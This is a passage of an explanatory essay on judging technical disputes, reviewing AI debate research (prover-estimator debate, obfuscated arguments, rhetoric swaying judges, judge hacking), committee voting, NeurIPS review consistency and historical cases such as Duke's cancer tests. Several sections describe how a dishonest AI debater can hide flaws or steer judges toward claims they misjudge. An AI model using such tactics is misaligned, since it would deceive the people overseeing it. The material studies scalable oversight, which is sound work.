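Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a procedure in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes a claim, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely it is to be true. They then continue as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into smaller claims that would settle it.
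2. Bob estimates how likely the smaller claims are to be true.
3. Alice gains points if the new estimates conflict with his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they conflict in the other direction.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with it.
5. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose she presents ten smaller claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can estimate that each claim has a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate will be off by only 0.1. If she hides a mistake the same way in the next round, his error there will be at most 0.01. Alice gains almost nothing from obfuscation because she earns so little by pointing to such small errors.

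This works only if Bob's estimates are good. He improves them by practising against Alice's strategy and correcting the errors it detects, until it can hardly distinguish his estimates from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can do this with computing power comparable to hers. AI systems could practise this way, but a human critic has no copies of the author to practise against.

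Protecting an honest Alice is harder, because Bob can cast doubt on a correct argument by giving many of its parts a slightly lower probability. The procedure therefore requires her argument to be stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion drawn from them may change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Alice must also be able to answer every question her argument raises.

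Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose two thirds of the studies did. The claim would fail only if at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, were overturned. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a quarter of the favourable ones are wrong is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together. This limit is four times the chance of error in a single study, so ρ is 4.

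A proof in which every step is essential is much less suitable. Imagine such a proof with 1,024 steps, which Alice divides in half ten times. An error in either half ruins the whole, so ρ is 2 at each division. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average score of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1),

where d is the number of divisions. Here that is 1/2,048, although the final round alone can be worth up to one point. To tell honest from dishonest provers, Bob has to hold a dishonest one's gains below this tiny margin. The bound on his computation grows with the inverse square of the margin, which contributes a factor of more than four million. Checking all 1,024 steps would be cheaper.

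When Alice has no stable argument, the procedure rejects her claim even if it is true. In terms of objections, s would be high, but f would also be high for correct work that depends on a long chain of essential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they consider rejecting a true claim safer than accepting a false one. They also think people should distrust arguments that depend very precisely on many uncertain judgments. That is reasonable for conclusions drawn from experience, but it would be a strange rule for mathematics, where a fragile argument can still be correct.

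An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false. The current version's last three authors found and corrected the error. The result is purely theoretical so far, with no evidence on how people would perform as estimators or judges.

An editor could still borrow the idea of asking for extra support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare their procedure to code review, where a reviewer who can't find a bug may know where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Similarly, a critic who suspects an error in a long calculation could ask the authors to reach the same result by a second method.

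### When the judge cannot check the explanation

A critic may find the flaw and still be unable to demonstrate it. Irving and colleagues give a simple example in an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a computer program that could recognise a digit from a few pixels. Two AI debaters saw the whole picture, and one argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing real pixels until six were showing. The program identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but 88.9% after debates in which the dishonest debater had to choose its wrong answer in advance.

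Successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The honest debater could refute such a lie if it could point to the blank space where, for example, an 8 would have had a line, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels with ink on them.

Human experts face a similar restriction when their knowledge comes from experience. A statistician may see at once that 22 heatwaves can't support such a small p-value, but the editor has no reason to trust this impression. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of an answer even when they can't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check. The statistician can demonstrate the problem with a short simulation, but in other disputes the only demonstration may be very long. *Debate, Oracles, and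 Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes the same point about AI systems, whose reasoning may be short in a form that another AI can check but far too long to write out for a person.

A judge doesn't need to understand everything, though. Irving and colleagues imagine a critic who says that the first mistake in a proof of several thousand pages is a particular lemma about unfamiliar mathematical objects. The proof's author breaks the lemma into small inferences. If the critic accepts the premises of one inference but rejects a conclusion that obviously follows, the judge can reject the objection without knowing what the objects are. The critic can't then dispute the premises, having already said that the first mistake was in the lemma. Irving and colleagues say they are somewhat uneasy about this procedure, because someone might slip in an inference that looks logical only to a person who doesn't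 understand the words.

### When the judge prefers the better-sounding side

The remaining premise is that judges recognise a fault once someone has explained it. Irving and colleagues worried that people would judge an argument by whether they already believed its conclusion. Barnes and Christiano got poor decisions from judges they hired online, partly because some were inattentive or reasoned badly. They then accepted only people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges were careful but not experts.

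Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater can win votes by rhetoric. They had 369 people each judge one debate about a short detective story that the judge had not read. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both had access to the whole story and had instructions not to invent facts. In most debates, one side used one of four techniques:

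| Technique | What the debater did | Shift towards that side, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built later arguments around facts from its opening speech | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Fallacies | Relied on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal terms that added nothing | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
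| Extra length | Used more words and one additional supporting reason | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
| All four together | | 8.6 (2.9 to 14.2) |

The combined effect is statistically significant, but none of the individual effects is. Only 72 to 76 people judged debates with each technique, and the differences between the techniques could easily be due to chance. The result for extra length is also hard to interpret because these debaters gave an additional reason. Goldberg and colleagues' padded reviews are better evidence about length alone, since the padding added nothing useful.

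Liu and colleagues selected the debates for their likely effect. Six language models first judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the side using the technique and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. Rhetoric that wasn't selected this way would probably affect people less. But someone who wants to win a dispute can also test several versions of a reply on a language model and send the most persuasive one.

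The first speaker won 71% of the votes in debates where neither side used a technique, 67% when the first speaker used one, and 50% when the second speaker did. The combined effect of 8.6 points is half the difference between the last two percentages. Only second speakers did better with a technique than without one. This comparison is uncertain because just 72 people judged the debates without a technique, but the results don't clearly show that the techniques help whichever side uses them.

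The judges were also poor at the task itself. They were right in about 52% of all the debates and did no better when neither side used a technique. Their discrimination was therefore about 0.03, far below that of the judges in the earlier debates about short stories. Calculated from the reported counts, their accuracy was roughly 60% when the debater accusing the real culprit used a technique and 43% when the other debater did. People who can barely tell which side is right may be unusually easy to influence by means other than the merits of the arguments.

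Liu and colleagues also report that judges were more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). They attribute this to the order of speaking, but that side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two. Among judges who explained their decisions, 72% and 66% were right about the first two stories, but only 51% and 29% about the other two, so the first two may have been easier. Because stories may differ in this way, the results for the techniques may not carry over to other stories either, though that comparison is fairer because both sides used the techniques in every story.

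Noticing a technique did not make judges more accurate. Afterwards, the researchers asked the judges which side had seemed more biased in its style or reasoning. The 88 people who correctly named the side that had used a technique had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who had judged such a debate. But only 52% of the 88 had identified the culprit, about the same as the 51% of the others. This lower trust without better accuracy resembles the scepticism that opposing experts produced in mock jurors. People may also have been less willing to call a side biased after voting for it.

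The nine judges who explained their decision by pointing to a contradiction or inconsistency all identified the culprit. Eight of them had judged a debate with a technique in it, and only two of the eight sided with the debater who used it, compared with 63% of the other judges who gave reasons. However, all nine had judged the easiest story, in which a mother claims that her missing son's packed lunch was still on the kitchen counter, but it was in his locker at school. If nine people were picked at random from the 60 who explained their decisions about this story, the chance that all nine were right would be about 4%. Their perfect score is weak evidence because the researchers compared eight kinds of explanation.

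The idea that contradictions protect judges is still plausible, because checking one requires less trust than weighing two accounts of a suspect's behaviour. For instance, the pause in the wireless sensor's code would contradict the paper however well the authors wrote their reply. More generally, 77% of the judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 46% of those who gave other reasons. But physical evidence hardly came up in the two hardest stories, and in the easiest one, the judges who relied on it did slightly worse than the others.

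If the critic uses rhetoric and the author doesn't, an effect like this makes the judge more likely to uphold any objection, valid or not. Suppose a judge upholds 84% of valid objections and 16% of invalid ones, as in the debates between people. The techniques multiplied the odds of siding with the debater who used them by about 1.44. If they did the same here, the judge would uphold about 88% of valid objections and 22% of invalid ones, with almost no change in how well they told the two apart. If 5% of all objections were valid, the share of upheld objections that were valid would fall from 22% to 18%. If only the author used the techniques, the judge would uphold both valid and invalid objections less often. Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides used them.

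Liu and colleagues caution that the effects may differ in scientific disputes. A debate about a detective story can depend on which account of a suspect sounds more likely. Technical disputes often contain something the editor can check, which limits what persuasion can achieve. The experiment doesn't show, for example, that persuasive rhetoric could lead an editor to dismiss a contradiction between a paper and its code.

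Persuasion probably matters more in disputes that depend on interpretation or that the editor has no time to check. Debate relies on the two sides being about equally strong, and Irving and colleagues note that a much stronger debater may tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. A critic who writes a valid objection alone may therefore lose to authors who use a more skilful AI system to write their reply. Letting both sides use the same system would even out the quality of the writing, but it would not help a critic who could not explain the flaw to the system.

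## Committees, votes and deliberation

An editor who doubts their own judgment can refer a dispute to a committee, whose members may vote on it, discuss it, or do both. Whether this helps depends on how often each member is right and whether the members make the same mistakes.

### Two committees reading the same papers

NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, has twice tested how much the decision on a paper depends on who makes it. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe sending about a tenth of the 2014 submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test from 2021, in which the committees did not know that a second copy of the paper existed.

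| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Papers with conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Conflicts expected if both had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |

Beygelzimer and colleagues also found that, of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021.

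Two committees that drew lots would still agree about many papers, because both would reject most of them. In 2021 each committee accepted 22.7% of the papers on average. At random, they would have disagreed about 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of all papers, and each would have rejected 77.3% of the papers that the other accepted. The real committees were more consistent than that, but closer to a lottery than to full agreement. (The 2021 count treats 118 papers as agreed rejections because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed about 26.6%.)

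These figures are only indirect evidence about rulings on particular objections. A committee also considers whether a paper is new, important and clearly written. Two committees may therefore agree that an objection is valid but disagree about whether it matters enough to reject the paper. The experiment also counts two committees as agreeing if they reject the same paper for different reasons, one valid and one invalid, or if both overlook an error and accept the paper.

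After the 2021 conference, the organisers asked the area chairs and their supervisors to compare the two sets of reviews for papers on which the committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the respondents said the paper was a borderline case with no real disagreement. In another 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. The answers covered only 99 of the 203 papers, and both committees answered for just 18.

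In some of these cases, one committee found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other missed. This is a difference in finding errors rather than judging them, because the committee that missed the flaw never ruled on it.

The 2021 organisers' policy on "fatal flaws" came closest to a ruling. They accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other committee had found a flaw such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. They rejected four papers for this reason. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and together they set conditions that both papers eventually met. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the two disagreements were about how serious the flaw was.

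The committees also agreed little on the narrower question of whether a paper needed an ethics review. Of the duplicated papers, one set of committees flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to individual reviewers. They used a statistical model to divide each 2014 score into the paper's quality, the reviewer's general leniency and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After differences in leniency were removed, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that the paper's other reviewers did not share.

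Consistent decisions can still be wrong. Two committees that both chose papers by the number of references, for example, would agree perfectly. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that, since some errors are unavoidable, it may be better if committees make different ones, because then no type of paper is always treated unfairly. This variation also allows a vote to correct individual mistakes.

### When a majority does better than one judge

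In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose an odd number of judges vote on a question with two possible answers, each judge is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. As judges are added, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 if p is above one half and falls toward 0 if p is below one half.

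With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has the probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time (0.343 for all three being right, plus 0.441 for exactly two). If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time (0.064 + 0.288). With nine judges, the figures would be about 90% and 27%.

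The theorem applies separately to valid and invalid objections, so an adjudicator's overall accuracy is not enough to tell whether a vote will help. A majority upholds more of the valid objections than a single adjudicator does if s is above one half, but it upholds fewer of the invalid ones only if f is below one half. The table applies the formula to two sets of rates from earlier experiments, assuming errors are independent.

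| | One judge | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Debates between people about short stories: s | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| f | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| s − f | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Consultancies about COVID-19 claims: s | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| f | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| s − f | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Three judges of the COVID-19 claims would side with a wrong consultant more often than one judge does, and overall accuracy would rise only from about 60% to 62%.

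A majority can also outvote the one person who understands the problem. Suppose a panel on the heatwave dispute consists of a statistician who is right 95% of the time and two editors who are each right 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 62% of the time. Asking only the statistician would be far more accurate, provided whoever consults the panel knows which member to ask.

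### How many votes a panel is worth

Condorcet's theorem assumes that judges err independently, but people who judge the same dispute often have the same training and read the same misleading argument. Three editors who each look up the test used in the heatwave paper may all find it described as "distribution-free" and reject the objection for the same bad reason.

The usual measure of this overlap is the correlation between two judges' errors, ρ. It is 0 if one judge's mistake says nothing about whether the other is mistaken, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. Averaging K independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by K. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)ρ. The panel therefore averages out errors only as well as a smaller number of independent votes would:

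K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

Five judges with a correlation of 0.4 are worth 5 / 2.6, or about 1.9 independent votes. A panel of any size with this correlation is worth at most 2.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine AI models with an average correlation of 0.39 were worth about 2.2 votes on a language task. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

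How often the majority is right depends on how shared errors arise, as well as on the number of effective votes. Suppose that in 40% of disputes, something makes all the judges rule the same way, and that in the other 60% they err independently. The correlation between any two judges is then 0.4. If each judge is right 70% of the time in both kinds of dispute, a majority of three is right 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.784 = 75% of the time, compared with 78% if they always erred independently. With an unlimited number of judges, the majority would still be right only 88% of the time, because extra votes can't correct a mistake that everyone makes.

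A unanimous committee vote is weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the members of each committee had read the same reviews and could discuss the paper before making their recommendations, so their votes were not independent. For 24 papers, two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

### Votes and discussion after a debate

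Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether votes or discussion improve people's judgments of debates. They report results for 507 people recruited online and divided among five procedures. The debates covered ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, including exoplanets, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft.

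Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have developed aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. The researchers kept the number who chose the true statement roughly equal to the number who chose the false one. Participants then chose between two specific statements on the same subject, read a debate about them and chose again. Each person judged only one debate.

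Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. In one debate, the first copy argued that the United States had restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and mentioned that Concorde had entered service in 1976. The second claimed that research had shown such flights weren't viable, and that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Participants were told not to look anything up and, unlike the judges in the debates about short stories, had no verified quotations to rely on.

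The table shows how often people chose the correct specific statement. A dash means that the procedure included no discussion.

| Procedure | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question about a related topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
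| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Three gains in accuracy are statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons: the gain for a single judge after a debate and the gains for the two kinds of vote.

All of these figures are close to the 50% that guessing would produce. Among single judges, 53 of 92 were right (57.6%, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%). Discrimination was about 0.15, compared with 0.68 in the debates between people about short stories. The judges had also started below chance, which left more room for improvement.

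Two other groups went through the same steps before their discussions began, and their accuracy rose by only 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, 48.5% of the 324 people were right before the debate and 58.6% were right afterward. This gain of about ten points is a better estimate of debate's effect on a single judge than the first group's 16 points.

Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy fell slightly. After debates, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68. But the final accuracy of the two groups differed by only nine points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of 92 and 80 people.

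Carro and colleagues also tested whether participants had learned something more general by asking some of them about a related topic instead of the one debated. These participants were 58.4% accurate, almost the same as those who answered the debated question. The researchers take this to suggest that the benefit carries over. However, the comparison is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, and 58.4% was not significantly better than chance.

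The researchers sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read a debate on the same question, and calculated what each group would have decided by majority vote. This is a fairly clean test of Condorcet's theorem, because the members of a group never influenced each other. Three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time should be right by majority about 63% of the time, and the groups were right 62.5% of the time. The match is only approximate, because the groups did not include everyone in the combined sample and some questions were probably harder than others.

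The vote weighted by confidence was right in 47 of the 72 groups, compared with 45 for the simple majority. Confidence was somewhat related to accuracy. In a pooled sample of judgments made after debates, 61% were correct overall. Among the 28% of judgments with a confidence of at least 85, 75% were correct.

The weighted vote's average accuracy of 65.3% also conceals a large difference between groups. The vote was right in 86% of cases where most members had started with the true general belief, but in 44% where most had started with the false one. The latter groups had improved by 25 points but were still less accurate than a coin toss. The average covers equal numbers of both kinds of group, so it would be lower in a population where more people held the false belief.

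Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked in an online chat for 3 to 10 minutes. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part, but they did not have to agree. Only 13 of 127 people changed their answer, six from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

In another group, each person chatted with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. The gain of about three points could be due to chance.

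Discussion seemed more useful in the mock trial about industrial chemicals, but there a lawyer had given the students a specific flaw to discuss. The participants in the debate experiment had all read the same unverified claims and could not look anything up. Discussion may help mainly when one member knows something that the others can check. In the heatwave dispute, for example, a statistician could show the other panel members a simulation.

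The NeurIPS reviewers had better access to evidence, but discussion did not bring the two committees much closer together. In 2021, the correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had discussed the papers. If these exchanges had corrected many mistakes, the scores should have converged more, although a large part of each score reflects taste.

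Another weakness of the debate experiment is that no subject experts checked the statements it treated as true, which the researchers took from sources such as NASA. One general statement was that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which a well-informed participant could reasonably dispute. Errors of this kind would make judges look less accurate than they were.

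### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, with different results. They instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief, so about half would start out wrong. Majority votes by panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% afterward, which is not a significant change. Panels of seven did not do significantly better.

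Discussion made these model judges conform to the majority. After reading the debate, a judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer during the discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, dissenting judges changed their answers 54% of the time and majority judges 5%, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

Lone judges who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong (26% versus 18%). The pattern reversed in panels of different models with different demographic descriptions. The reversal was clear only in panels of seven, whose members' accuracy rose from 58% to 64% through discussion. The researchers changed the models and the descriptions at the same time, so either could be responsible.

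These results are poor evidence about human committees. The models were partly following an instruction to hold a certain belief, whereas the people had their own beliefs. The human discussion groups showed no comparable loss of accuracy, and they did not have to reach a consensus.

### Mistakes that a dishonest debater can look for

Shared errors are more dangerous when someone tries to exploit them, a problem known as judge hacking. Carro and colleagues summarise an argument by Voudouris, Witte and colleagues (2026) about debates that split a claim into smaller ones, as in the dispute over the number of primes. If a judge makes systematic errors, a dishonest debater can win by steering the debate towards a claim that the judge will get wrong. The judge's average accuracy then matters less than their lowest accuracy on any claim the debater can steer towards.

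Random errors are easier to deal with than systematic ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats the human judge as someone who may answer the same question differently each time, so a procedure can reduce random error by asking repeatedly. If a judge is wrong about 5% of the time, at random, asking nine times and taking the majority answer would leave about one mistake in 30,000. But if the judge always gets the same 5% of claims wrong, asking again doesn't help. A dishonest debater needs only one claim that the judge gets wrong, and an argument with 20 unrelated claims would have a 64% chance of containing at least one.

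Voudouris and colleagues propose that diverse juries could reduce this risk. Suppose three judges each misjudge 5% of claims, and their errors are independent. A majority will be wrong about only 0.7% of claims, and the chance that a 20-claim argument contains at least one such claim falls from 64% with a single judge to about 14%. If all three judges misjudge the same claims, the chance stays at 64%, and adding more judges with the same weakness would not lower it.

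The judges therefore need to make different mistakes, which may have little to do with how different they are as people. Editors from three countries may all have learned, wrongly, that a "distribution-free" test needs no assumptions. A panel with a statistician, a climate scientist and an epidemiologist would be more likely to include someone who knows better, but the statistician would still have to persuade one of the others.

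The experiment with people supports the part of the argument about shared errors. Groups in which most members began with the same false belief usually still voted for the wrong answer after the debate. The experiment provides much less evidence about the remedy, because Carro and colleagues did not compare diverse groups of people with groups of similar people, and the small advantage of weighting votes by confidence may be due to chance.

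Their debaters also had to defend assigned statements and could not search for claims that judges tend to get wrong. As the researchers acknowledge, the results therefore describe average accuracy, not the worst case. A closer test would first identify which claims each person misjudges, then form some panels of people who misjudge the same claims and others of people who misjudge different ones. A dishonest debater who knew which claims the panelists misjudge could then choose which claims to argue.

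## Technical disputes that were first decided wrongly

Real disputes don't come with known answers, but later evidence sometimes shows that the first decision was probably wrong. In some of the disputes below, the people in charge dismissed a valid objection or left it unanswered. In others, they upheld an objection that turned out to be wrong. Some mistakes lasted a few days, and one lasted 15 years.

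### Cancer tests with reversed labels

In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published a method for predicting which chemotherapy would help a cancer patient. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and the most resistant of a standard set of cancer cell lines and looked for genes whose activity differed between the two groups. They then built a model that classified patients by the activity of those genes.

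Two statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center tried to reproduce the results for colleagues who wanted to use the method. Baggerly and Coombes (2009) recount in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* that the numbers for one drug, doxorubicin, looked wrong. The Duke group had tested their model on samples from 122 leukaemia patients and listed 23 as sensitive to the drug and 99 as resistant. The study that had supplied the samples listed 94 as sensitive and 28 as resistant. The statisticians suggested that the Duke group had swapped the labels. If so, a test that seemed accurate would recommend the drug to the patients it would not help.

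*Nature Medicine* printed this objection in 2007 with a reply from Potti and Nevins, who insisted that the labels were accurate and that others had since used the method successfully. The journal did not rule on who was right.

The data that the Duke group posted with their reply made the dispute much easier to check. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct. One of them appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. After the statisticians contacted the journal, the Duke group published a correction and posted a new list of 95 samples, of which only 80 were distinct. Six of those were labeled both sensitive and resistant. Another 29 were resistant according to the Duke group but sensitive according to the original study.

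The other predictors had similar faults. In the list of 45 genes for the drug cisplatin, most entries were off by one row, so the list named each gene's neighbour in the table instead. After correcting for this, Baggerly and Coombes could match 41 of the genes to the output of the Duke group's own software. The remaining four were the ones the Duke group had cited as a biological reason to believe the result, and the experiment had not measured two of them.

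A later study claimed to validate the method on breast cancer patients and suggested that using it might have raised the response rate from 44% to 70%. For the best-performing drug, the study reported a 94% chance that a patient who responded had a higher score than one who did not. Baggerly and Coombes tried to reconstruct the scores and got 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

By then Duke was using the tests to choose treatments in three clinical trials. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), the National Cancer Institute contacted the university in autumn 2009. The university suspended the trials in October and had outside experts review the tests. The trials resumed in February 2010, after the review.

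The Institute of Medicine later criticised the Duke investigators for a lack of transparency towards journals, other researchers and the external review committee. The reviewers may therefore have ruled without evidence that would have changed their minds. It is less likely that they ruled wrongly because the objection was hard to check. The errors were hard to find, because the posted data had no gene names and the statisticians had to match 8,958 rows by their numbers. But once they reported that the same sample carried opposite labels, anyone with the list could confirm it in minutes.

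The Institute of Medicine reports that in July 2010, more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics researchers wrote to the director of the National Cancer Institute about the tests. The trials stopped again on 23 July, after enrolling 127 patients, and never resumed. The authors retracted the original paper in January 2011, more than three years after the journal had printed the objection. They said they could not reproduce crucial experiments.

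The National Cancer Institute's experience with another Duke test suggests how much the missing evidence mattered. When it approved a trial of this test, for lung cancer, it had neither the data nor the computer code. It was worried enough to insist that the test not guide anyone's treatment, but it let the trial go ahead. Two years later it requested both and found that the model was unstable and that an earlier validation could not be reproduced. (It also had more reason to be suspicious the second time.)

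Duke's own review committee apparently relied on the journals' acceptance of the papers. The university eventually surveyed 162 researchers who had worked on 40 papers with Potti, none of whom had called for a retraction before it contacted them. A Duke official testified that two thirds of those papers would need a full or partial retraction.

### Letters about 58 clinical trials

Journals sometimes leave an objection unresolved by not printing it. Clinical trial researchers are supposed to announce in advance which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths or days in hospital. If they later drop some outcomes and add others without saying so, they can report whichever look best. When a trial tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level, a useless treatment has a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result.

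*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the outcomes reported in newly published trials in five leading medical journals with the outcomes announced beforehand. All five journals had endorsed guidelines against unexplained changes. The team found misreporting in 58 trials and sent the journals a correction letter about each. The journals published 23 of the letters. Some published every letter they received and others published none.

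The editors could compare the announced outcomes with the published ones, so missing evidence cannot explain their wrong decisions. Goldacre and colleagues concluded that many editors misunderstood what correct reporting required. The editors also had an interest in rejecting the criticisms, because each letter implied that their journal had broken a rule it publicly supported.

Still, an editor may decline to print a letter because the discrepancy seems too minor to deserve the space, without judging the criticism wrong. The critics also decided for themselves which trials were misreported, so an editor who disputed a letter may sometimes have been right.

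### A counterexample to a famous mathematician's theorem

One of a theorem's authors took 15 years to accept an objection to it, even though mathematicians publish their arguments in full, which should make a disputed proof easier to judge than a disputed experiment.

In 1991, Michael Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about homotopy types. A shape's homotopy type consists of the properties that survive stretching and bending without tearing. Mathematicians can describe it by listing the shape's points, the paths between points, the ways of deforming one path into another, the ways of deforming those deformations, and so on. This description is called an ∞-groupoid. It is strict if the rules for combining paths and deformations hold exactly, not just up to a further deformation. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that strict ∞-groupoids of a certain kind could describe every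 homotopy type.

In October 1998, Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, argued that they cannot describe the surface of a ball. The reason is that there are two ways to combine deformations. Write a ∗ b for doing one after the other and a ∘ b for placing them side by side. In a strict groupoid, the two operations must satisfy

(a ∘ b) ∗ (c ∘ d) = (a ∗ c) ∘ (b ∗ d).

Now suppose that a and b both start and end with the path that stays at a single point, and let e be the deformation that leaves this path unchanged. Combining anything with e has no effect, so

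a ∗ b = (a ∘ e) ∗ (e ∘ b) = (a ∗ e) ∘ (e ∗ b) = a ∘ b,

and also

a ∗ b = (e ∘ a) ∗ (b ∘ e) = (e ∗ b) ∘ (a ∗ e) = b ∘ a.

The two operations are therefore the same, and the order of a and b makes no difference. On the surface of a ball, changing the order gives the same result only up to a further deformation, which contains information about the shape that a strict groupoid cannot represent.

Simpson proved that the problem affects any method that turns strict groupoids into shapes and preserves certain basic properties. Kapranov and Voevodsky had stated in two propositions that their method preserved those properties, so either their main result or at least one of the propositions had to be false. Simpson's proof did not show which.

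No journal or committee ruled on the dispute, so Kapranov and Voevodsky had to judge it themselves. In his lecture *Univalent Foundations* (2014), Voevodsky recalled that they had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. He was sure they were right until the autumn of 2013. One reason he gave was that Simpson could not point to a mistake in the theorem's proof, so the mistake might just as well have been in the counterexample. Another was that he and Kapranov were well known by 1998, and other mathematicians quietly stopped using the theorem without challenging them about it.

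A later paper, *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* ("identity arrows" are steps that change nothing, like e above), reports Simpson's conclusion that one of the two papers had to contain an error. *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) says that most specialists seemed to believe Simpson by then, but that it was still unclear where the mistake was. *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020) traced it to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4. That sentence claimed that a series of elementary steps always leads from one diagram to another, and the 2020 paper gave a counterexample.

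Voevodsky described a second mistake that he handled very differently. A key lemma in a paper he had written in 1992–93 was false, although several groups of mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars. He discovered this in 1999–2000 while lecturing on the paper, as a colleague, Pierre Deligne, checked every step. Voevodsky then proved a weaker lemma that was sufficient for the argument and published the corrected version in 2006. This time he knew which step was wrong. He had also found the mistake himself, which may have made it easier to accept.

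A neutral editor might have settled the dispute with Simpson sooner. Nobody could point to the faulty step, as with an obfuscated argument, but the core of Simpson's counterargument is only a few pages long, and an expert could have checked all of it.

### A misconduct finding that failed on appeal

In 1986, Thereza Imanishi-Kari, David Baltimore and colleagues reported in the journal *Cell* that after they inserted an antibody gene into mice, the animals' own genes often produced antibodies that resembled those of the inserted gene. That May, Margot O'Toole, a junior researcher in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, found 17 notebook pages that seemed to contradict the paper.

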